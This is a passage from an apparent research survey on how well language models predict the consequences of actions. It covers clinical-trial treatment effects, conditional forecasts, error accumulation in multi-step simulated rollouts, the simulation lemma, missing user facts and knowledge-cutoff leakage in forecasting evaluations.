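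Koyun also checked whether Sonnet's predictions depended on what each group received. Swapping the descriptions of the two groups should reverse the sign of the predicted difference. It did in 86% of the 742 cases where Sonnet's original prediction was not close to zero. The figure for the registry-trained model was 7%. Replacing the real treatment with an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine, made Sonnet's squared error 87% larger than hiding the treatment did. Both checks used an earlier version of the prompt, which also included group descriptions posted with the results, but they are good evidence that Sonnet responds to what each group received.

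The 0.20 understates how much the treatment contributes, because a trial's disease, outcome measure and eligibility rules often reveal what kind of drug it tests even when the name is hidden. From the prompts with the treatment hidden, Haiku guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and the exact drug 21% of the time. Predictions in the "hidden" condition therefore already benefit from some knowledge of the treatment. Koyun calls interventional skill a lower bound because it measures only what knowing the specific treatment adds.

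Memorization could bias the figure in the other direction. If a trial's results were in a model's training data, the drug's name may help the model recall them. Sonnet's training data run to January 2026, so none of the test trials are new to it. Llama's end in December 2023, before the results of 152 of the trials, which supply 217 contrasts, could have been included. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 on these contrasts and 0.10 on the rest. The difference suggests memorization, but the 95% interval for the newer trials, −0.10 to 0.12, includes both zero, which would mean that the skill was all memory, and 0.10, which would mean that memory made no difference. The result is inconclusive for Llama and provides no direct evidence about Sonnet.

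A developer could run the same test on a simulator of advice by hiding what the person did, but the test would be valid only with outcomes from randomized experiments. In the start-up records, someone who joined probably had savings, so revealing that they joined would improve the prediction even if joining had no effect. The simulator would then appear to have interventional skill without any causal knowledge.

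### Predicting the results of other experiments

Social scientists have run many experiments that could be used to test how well a model predicts the effect of an action. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 476 effects. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. A high correlation means that larger predictions tend to go with larger effects, but the predictions can still be the wrong size. Gui and Toubia point out that the raw predictions were systematically too large.

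Other early results were more uneven. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Good personal advice depends on interactions, since the start-up helps people with savings and harms people without them. In 276 economics field experiments, which study what people do in ordinary life, a language model picked the right result about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries.

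The best recent results come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The studies' results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models could not search the web. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was eligible for 862 of the 1,459 questions, from 21 of the 36 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect.

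Astra thus removed about 39% of the average-effect benchmark's error, and memory is unlikely to explain this. But this figure corresponds to the 57.0% in the clinical test, not the 0.20, because Vivalt did not repeat the forecasts with the treatment hidden. A forecaster could do fairly well just by learning which outcomes rarely change much.

Simulating people one by one has worked less well than asking a model for the effect directly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 real participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. Compared with two standard regression methods, the language models' errors were 1.07 times as large when predicting individual answers and 2.10 times as large when predicting the effects of the interventions.

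Making the simulated people more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, which gave the most accurate individual answers for all three models. A developer who checked only those answers would have chosen this prompt. But it also increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do for the environment, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale.

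Errors were largest for actions, and one cause seems to be that simulated behavior follows belief too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A simulator with this fault would greatly overestimate how often people act on advice that convinces them.

The models in Li and Ji's study are old and small, but *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found a similar weakness in two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Models did not reproduce how the interventions changed behavior, even after training on related trials or on a pilot of the same trial. Models can predict the direction of an effect more easily than its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated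 groups discussing foreign policy, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons.

These studies differ in their models, topics and outcomes, so they cannot show that direct forecasting is the better method. But the difference between the methods matters for consequence simulators. These often write out what one person does and experiences, so they are closer to the simulated participants than to Vivalt's forecasts.

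Language models also have difficulty predicting how machine learning experiments will turn out. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models how much a proposed change would alter the result of a training run. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

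### Conditional forecasts

Developers can also ask a model for a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely Y is if X is done. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial service that forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run, so that the two answers stay consistent.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that their performance on conditional questions is less certain. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters.

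Progress is hard to measure because a conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. Prediction markets have to refund the bets when it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence which condition comes true. Advice is a clear example. If a simulator wrongly predicts that joining start-ups goes badly, an assistant that relies on it will advise against joining, fewer people will join, and the error may never be noticed.

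A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what an action would cause. Alexander asks whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would make a bad economy in 2027 more likely. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad whoever won. In that case, a forecast that links a Democratic victory to a bad economy would be correct, but it would not show whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

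Alexander suggests asking an AI for forecasts under many combinations of conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but feasible for a model. This is the same calculation as the formula with u above, and it works only with the right factors. In the start-up example, the factors should include savings but not whether the company survives, because joining affects someone's income largely through the company's success, and comparing people whose companies all survived would hide that risk. The method also cannot correct for factors nobody thinks to include. Alexander notes that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

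Consistency is easier to check than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against a model's probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent. They found substantial inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. This test can expose a bad simulator, but an inaccurate one can still pass. For example, a simulator that put the chance of success at 86% and the chance of failure at 14% would be consistent but still wrong about the effect of joining.

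### Changing one thing in a simulated world

In a computer game, researchers can observe what happens both with and without an action. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. The researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and ran the altered copy to obtain a true answer for P(Y | do(X)). In two pilots, which gave a civilization 500 gold or a new form of government, all nine models made better forecasts on average when they took the change into account. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, not a full test.

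Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with the same game, using 475 worlds and 11 kinds of change. They scored predicted effects with a measure called capture:

capture = 1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the real effects).

Predicting no effect gives a capture score of 0. If a change adds 10 points and a model predicts a gain of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, even though the direction is right. Ten of the eleven models predicted directions better than chance, but all eleven had negative capture scores in the main setting. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after edits that made no real difference as after edits that did.

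Lack of knowledge was part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone and 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. Noise in the game limits the score to about 0.39.

The test also measured whether good forecasters give good advice. Four models advised another AI that was playing the game. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts, but its advice lowered the player's score by 0.66 points compared with letting the player review its own plan. Sol's advice raised the score by 1.40 points and Opus's by 1.28. Li and colleagues link useful advice to skill at predicting interventions and at inferring hidden facts, such as an opponent's personality. The second link looks stronger in their data. The four advisers rank in the same order for usefulness as for inferring hidden facts, while Sol had the lowest overall intervention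 score even though its advice helped. With only four advisers, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

### How much causal knowledge text contains

Some researchers doubt that training on text can teach a model what actions cause. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn from passive text how likely an outcome is when something is observed, P(Y | X), while intelligent action requires knowing how likely it is when something is done, P(Y | do(X)). It favors models that take an action as an explicit input and predict the next state of the world, but concedes that these can also learn false causes if they train only on passive data. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) makes a similar argument about counterfactuals, noting that training data record only what happened.

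The premise is mostly true, but the conclusion is too strong. Text includes reports of experiments, explanations of how things work and instructions that people have tried out. A model that learns from text to predict the results section of a randomized trial has learned something about P(Y | do(X)). Koyun suggests that Sonnet's skill comes from training on text about pharmacology and the published effects of drug classes, which would explain why the simulator trained on the registry alone had none. Vivalt's forecasts are the strongest evidence that models can learn the effects of actions from text, because the results were new.

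Models do not always use the causal knowledge they have. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 real policy evaluation cases, with answers taken from published research. The models could apply causal knowledge, but they failed when the finding contradicted intuition. Reasoning step by step did not reliably fix this, possibly because the intuitive first step shaped the rest.

The amount of experimental evidence also varies greatly between subjects. Researchers have run thousands of randomized drug trials, but they can hardly assign people at random to quit their jobs. Most of what a model has read about quitting comes from people who chose to do it, and those who did well may be more inclined to write about it. On a question like this, a simulator's estimate is likely to be closer to the 86% in the records than to the 70% the person asking needs.

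## How errors build up over many simulated steps

A simulator usually predicts the consequences of career advice in steps. It predicts the first month, adds that prediction to its prompt, then predicts the second month from both, and continues this way. In such a rollout, later predictions build on any early error. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the start-up will win a big customer in March. It then predicts a pay rise in June and a mortgage in September, which are plausible if the March prediction is right, so a reader who checks each month against the one before will find nothing wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that a world model (any model that predicts how an environment changes) can fail in this way over long rollouts even when it predicts single steps accurately.

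### The arithmetic of long rollouts

If a simulator gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 60 steps right | All of 100 steps right | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 55% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 90% | 693 |

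A five-year simulation with monthly steps has 60 steps. The earlier worst-case calculation favored long simulations, but a simulator with 99% accuracy per step would complete all 60 without an error only 55% of the time.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of an error-free run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth of its value makes that number of steps about ten times as large. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects an error.

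Accuracy can fall as a run goes on, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even if the record contained no errors, and the more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. Larger models had the same weakness. "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not become less accurate after seeing earlier mistakes, and most leading models now work this way. However, avoiding new mistakes does not correct an old one, so a simulator that gets the customer wrong at the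 start will still get the mortgage wrong, even if its later reasoning is perfect.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because some errors fade. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps, the total is at most

ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

If each simulated step multiplies the existing error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε, then with L = 1.1 the error after 50 steps can be over 1,000 times ε. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 times ε. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dynamics that shrink errors "contractive". A wrong guess about one month's grocery bill probably shrinks this way, since next month's spending returns to normal, but a wrong guess about whether someone sold their house does not. In experiments with AI agents, Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, found that longer tasks allowed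 larger cascades of errors, but that the task and the model's ability limited their size. They also found that agents could keep taking individually valid actions after their overall picture of the task had become wrong.

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose a simulator is always right on the easy half of its cases and 98% accurate per step on the hard half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step rollouts without an error, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. All the errors occur in the hard cases, where only 13% of rollouts are error-free.

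### Testing one step at a time

The 59.9% in the table comes from *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. The model receives the complete state of the game, the rules and an action, and must write out the next state. GPT-4 did this correctly for at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed.

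The benchmark separates the direct effect of an action from changes that happen in the environment without further action. When a player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup in the sink then fills with water. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of direct effects but at most 49.7% of the environment's own changes. It did worse on the environment's changes when it had to predict both together, often leaving things as they were. A simulator of career advice that made the same error would track what the person does after joining the start-up but miss that the company is running out of money.

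Wang, Todd and colleagues calculated that accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps. They extrapolated this from single-step tests, each starting from the true previous state, and did not run ten-step simulations. The calculation counts a simulation as a failure if even one property of one object is wrong.

Models several generations newer than GPT-4 still have difficulty predicting indirect effects. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks from software, business tools, games, science and dialogue. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted the environment's response correctly in 49.57% of them. Average success across the models was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the things it named, and 5.1% when its effects spread to other things. Almost all the tasks in the last group are long audits in which one wrong value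 counts as failure, so length and strict grading account for part of the drop.

One of these audits shows how an early error carries into later reasoning. The right answer depended on a hidden number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times over 720 turns, and the record never showed it. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number was 89 and correctly approved the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied every rule correctly to that number, and denied the request. GlobeBench also tests single steps, each after a true history, so it does not measure how a simulator's own errors accumulate.

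### Testing whole rollouts

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on recorded interactions with five text environments. They measured how often the predicted next state exactly matched the real one, and they also ran complete rollouts. A typical household task was cooling a cup and putting it in a coffee machine (The Decoder, *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*).

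To test rollouts, the researchers had seven AI agents attempt tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start. These are the results for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Environment | Next state exactly right | Consistency ratio |
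|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (exploration puzzles) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 48.9% | single step only |

Multiplying TextWorld's 70.6% per-step accuracy over ten steps suggests that only 3% of rollouts would be free of errors, yet plans made in the simulator worked nearly as well as plans made in the real game. Exact matching counts a correct description as an error if the wording differs, and many real errors probably don't affect the task. In WebShop, the simulator was more accurate per step but less reliable overall. It predicted search results poorly, and an agent's later choices depend on them. When the researchers started the rollout with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly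 1.

Reliability also depended on which agent was acting. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behavior had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose unusual actions led to situations missing from the training data. Training on the same amount of data from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. A simulator trained mostly on people who follow all of the advice could have the same difficulty with a person who follows half of it.

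The number of simulated steps may matter less than whether any of them is hard. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o had to simulate the last part of a plan in the ByteSized32 games and judge the result. It became less accurate as it simulated more of the plan, but longer plans were not always harder, and the knowledge a task required mattered more than plan length. Yang and colleagues tested only plans that work, so their results don't measure how often a simulator would approve a plan that fails, which is the more dangerous mistake when rating advice.

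### Rollouts that do not feed on themselves

A simulator can predict the result of a series of actions without basing each prediction on the one before. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared three designs in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*. The recursive design makes one prediction per action and feeds each into the next. The direct design receives the whole list of planned actions and predicts only the final state. Their own design also receives the whole list, but writes down what each action changes. Ordinary code then applies these changes to the starting state, so the model never has to copy out facts that stay the same.

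In CEO-Bench, a simulated software company, all three designs scored between 92 and 94 out of 100 when predicting one step ahead. At ten steps, the recursive design scored 72.2, the direct design 78.5 and the list-of-changes design 81.7, though extra training accounts for part of its lead.

In Jericho, a set of text adventure games, a recursive model that worked from the full history predicted the game score more accurately than the list-of-changes design after one step, but less accurately after 20. Its error grew from 0.22 points to 4.69, while the other design's grew from 1.28 to 2.20.

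The researchers also planted a false fact in the starting description of the simulated company, a loss of $5,000 a week that did not exist. Averaged over one to ten steps, the recursive design dropped 11.1 points and the list of changes dropped 1.7. The recursive design's drop was already 8.0 points at the first step and was 12.0 at the tenth, so the error persisted more than it grew. Before its final training, the list of changes dropped 5.4 points, which suggests that both the training and the design helped. An irrelevant false fact did almost no harm to either design.

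### The simulation lemma

The formula p^t gives the chance that a rollout contains no error, but training depends on how far the predicted value of advice is from its true value. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, sets a limit on this difference.

Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and let g be the discount on each further step, written γ earlier. The total can then be at most 1/(1 − g). Let d be the largest share of probability that the simulator ever puts in the wrong place when it predicts the next step, and suppose it gets the rewards themselves right. If E is the largest possible error in the value of a policy, then

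E ≤ g × d/(1 − g) + g × E.

The first term covers a mistake in the next step, which can cost everything that follows. The second covers mistakes in later steps. Solving for E gives the lemma:

E ≤ g × d / (1 − g)².

The term 1 − g is squared because each step adds a new chance of error, and each error can affect every later step. With monthly steps, g = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The largest possible total is 100, so a simulator that misplaces only 1% of the probability each month could still be off by nearly the entire possible total. With d = 0.1, the limit is 990, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100.

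Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the standard proof goes on adding misplaced probability even after the total exceeds 100%. They derive the exact worst case, which for accurate rewards is

1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g × (1 − d)).

Small errors in each simulated step can add up to a large error when the simulator misses an event with permanent effects. For example, a simulator might predict that a job will pay 1 every month forever, when in reality there is a 1% chance each month of losing the job and never earning again. If future pay is discounted by 1% per month, the simulator values the job at 100, but its true value is about 50. If the 1% were only the chance of missing a single month's pay, the simulator would be wrong by about 1. A test of one-month predictions would give the simulator the same score in both cases, because each month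 it misplaces 1% of the probability in either case.

The lemma bounds the error in the estimated value of one policy. Lobel and Parr show that if developers choose the policy that looks best in the simulator, the loss compared with the truly best policy can be twice that bound. Both figures are worst cases, and calculating them for real advice would require a value for d, which nobody can measure for every situation a person might be in.

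### Drift in social events

In a household game, a program can check whether the cup is in the coffee machine, but there is no comparable check for "growing public worry about jobs lost to AI", the kind of event that Sun and colleagues' simulator links into chains. If the second event in a chain is wrong, no later step will reveal the error. Even if the simulator makes no errors, a long chain is unlikely to happen in full. If each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33% chance of happening.

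*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations of how opinions spread about real events with what actually happened. In the earlier simulators it examines, a language model summarizes the public mood, simulated people react to the summary, and their reactions feed into the next summary. If the simulated people adopt the majority view at a rate even slightly above its actual share of the population, the majority grows every round. An excess of two percentage points per round would turn a majority of 55% into one of 75% in ten rounds. Such a simulation tends to miss cases in which the public changes its mind.

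The researchers' alternative tracks individual opinions as well as the overall distribution, so simulated people can change their views gradually. The researchers measured its error with KL divergence, which is zero when the simulated and real distributions are identical. Over long runs, the divergence was 0.31, compared with 1.25 for the earlier method. For reversals of opinion, it was 0.54, compared with 1.64. Each simulation also began with a stretch of recorded behavior.

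Some errors in long social simulations appear early rather than building up over time. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned simulated people values based on survey data from different cultures and had them discuss topics such as labor and technology over many conversations. In nearly half of cases, the simulated people failed to show their assigned values within the first two conversations, while fewer than 7% later drifted substantially. Running a shorter simulation would not prevent the early failures.

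### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to simulate fewer steps. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps because of the squared term in the lemma. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes starting many short rollouts from different points in real experience. Simulating even one step can help if that step has important consequences. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone, so Li, Wang and colleagues had agents simulate it before paying. This raised the success rate of all seven agents. GPT-4o's, for example, rose from 29.4% to 33.9% with up to four checks. For career advice, however, stopping early leaves out the later consequences that made simulation necessary.

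Longer steps cover the same time with fewer predictions. Five years take 60 monthly steps but only five yearly ones. If the monthly accuracies simply multiply, a simulator with 99% accuracy per month gets a whole year right 88.6% of the time, so yearly steps are more accurate only if their error rate is below 11.4% per step. Yearly steps also leave out events within the year, such as a month in which someone can't pay the rent.

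Predicting the end state directly removes the intermediate steps. This fits the earlier evidence that models forecast the effects of experiments fairly well when asked for them outright. But this approach requires knowing every action in advance, and people change their plans when things go badly. Its predictions may also depend too little on the actions, a weakness that interventional skill is meant to detect. Wang, Gao and colleagues continued each simulated company's history into three futures, each with a different strategy. The direct and recursive models that worked from the raw history were worse at matching strategies to their outcomes than a forecaster that had no information about the strategy. Only the list of changes did reliably better.

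Resetting the rollout to observed facts produced the large improvement in WebShop, and only this remedy replaces a false premise with a true one. During training, though, a simulator of career advice can use real facts only at the start, such as the person's savings and the terms of the job offer. After the assistant has given its advice, the person could report what happened each month and the simulation could restart from those facts, but by then they may already have left their old job.

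## Facts the simulator does not have

A consequence simulator can reason correctly about causes and still be wrong because it lacks a fact. Some facts, such as layoffs a start-up announced last week, are too recent to be in the model's training data, which contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. Other facts never came up in the conversation, such as the user's savings, health, family or country. A newer model or a web search can supply many recent public facts, but not private ones such as the user's savings.

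### The right answer for the wrong person

Suppose a simulator correctly estimates that, in the start-up example, joining works out for 90% of people with savings and 50% of people without, while staying works out for 80% of both groups. Half of the people asking have savings, so if a user doesn't mention savings, the simulator's best estimate for joining is 70%, and it rates staying higher. The reasoning is sound, but no user's chance is actually 70%. For a user with savings it is 90%, so staying lowers their chance of success by 10 percentage points.

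Assuming a typical person when facts are missing can be worse. If 60% of the people asking had savings, a simulator that used the typical user every time would include savings and predict 90% for joining. The true average would be 74%, below the 80% for staying. People without savings would follow the advice to join, and their chances would fall from 80% to 50%. Running more rollouts would not expose the mistake, because all of them would feature someone with savings. About 90 in 100 would end well, and the estimate would look precise.

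One question about savings would avoid both mistakes.

### Asking, stating an assumption or guessing

Language models rarely ask for details that a request leaves out. Zhang, Bao and colleagues removed details from 250 real requests to a commercial assistant (*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, 2026). For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, the highest rate among the seven models tested.

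Telling Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions raised how often it did so from 2.0% to 47.2%, but it then also questioned 42.8% of users whose requests were complete. Zhang and colleagues got better results with training that rewarded questions that brought out missing information and led to better answers. The trained model asked questions on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. However, their simulated user answered every relevant question, which real people may not do.

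A model can also answer and state its assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and used a language model to classify their behavior. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often filled in missing facts without asking or saying so. For instance, a travel plan might assume that the user has a car, and someone who relies on public transport might discover the assumption only after booking a room. When a consequence simulator makes an unstated assumption like this, it bases every later step on it.

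A model may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification, and ask even less often when given retrieved documents. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task description with a meaningless placeholder. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol had no information about what to buy, yet it continued with ordinary actions in 94.6% of its responses. Some models' responses acknowledged that the task was missing and proceeded anyway.

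These studies tested assistants and agents, but simulators are usually the same kind of model. Their setup encourages guessing even more, because the prompt asks for a prediction and often nobody is available to answer questions about missing facts.

When a model has to give a single answer about local law without being told the country, it often assumes one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single best answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to the Chinese versions. Without that instruction, responses to English prompts often stayed general or compared countries.

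The prompts were bare phrases, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary requests. But a simulator that writes out one course of events is also likely to assume a particular country. If it applies US rules to an English speaker in Germany, it will get the person's benefits wrong in any rollout where the start-up fails. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of answers to information-seeking questions, penalizes answers that default to US institutions without a clear warning.

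### Ratings that change once the user is known

An evaluator that lacks facts about the user can approve harmful advice. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected three leading models' answers to general questions about health and money, and had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. When o3 had no information about the user, its average rating was about 5 (safe). When it also received the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debt, chronic illness and little social contact, it rated the same answers about 3 (somewhat unsafe). Adding five facts from the profile to the user's question improved the advice, but the rating rose only to almost 4.

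Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar pattern in real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated 5,657 health conversations twice, the second time with health-related facts from the user's earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations it first rated low-risk became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. For example, heavy lifting is safe for most adults but can be dangerous after surgery. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, so an assistant with access to past conversations could find some of the missing facts there.

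Neither study measured actual harm, and a model that reads a list of someone's illnesses may simply become more cautious. Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kempermann and colleagues found that o3 rated financial advice slightly higher when it had the profile of a user with low vulnerability.

### Testing on events the model may have read about

The knowledge cutoff also makes simulators hard to test. New outcomes can take years, so researchers often use past events. But a model may remember the outcome of an event before its cutoff, as it may have done with Dieselgate. A model may also know about events after its official cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November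 once the prompt included a later cutoff date. It could have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit.

Some researchers instruct the model to ignore everything it learned about events after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Telling models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of their advantage on events from before their training cutoffs.

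The researchers checked whether those events were simply easier to predict by comparing two models on questions about late 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's cutoff. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Almost 99% of the reasoning written by models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others.

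*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps to explain why. Three models "forgot" 82.5% of later facts when asked about them directly, but only 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions; o3 succeeded on about 50% and DeepSeek-R1 on about 70%. Consequence simulation consists largely of indirect effects, so a test of a simulator would depend on the kind of forgetting that prompts produce least reliably.

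### Prediction markets before and after the cutoff

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared forecasts on both sides of a cutoff without asking models to forget anything. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and gave six models only the question text. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
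|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |

Every model scored worse on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which suggests that memory did not help much. On the later questions, a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability would score about 0.216, and the Claude models beat that by only 0.024 to 0.033. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones.

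The split between earlier and later questions is not clean, because the training data of three Claude models extend past 30 June 2025, in one case to January 2026. Opus 4.1's training data end in March 2025, before all the later questions, and it still did better on those than on the earlier ones. The Qwen models have a cutoff of October 2023, and according to Li, Li and Cong both sets of questions came after it. Qwen's results improved on the later questions by about as much as Claude's did, which suggests that the later questions were easier and that memory gave Claude little overall advantage.

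The researchers argue that memory still matters for prominent events, which were relatively easy in the earlier set and hard in the later one. But Qwen2.5-32B, which could not have memorized either set, showed the same shift, so memory can't be the full explanation. The results may differ from those of the 477-question study because of the choice of questions. In that study, leakage was highest in politics and geopolitics and lowest in business, while many of the Polymarket questions concern sports, weather or cryptocurrency prices, which are probably harder to memorize.

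### How a search can leak the answer

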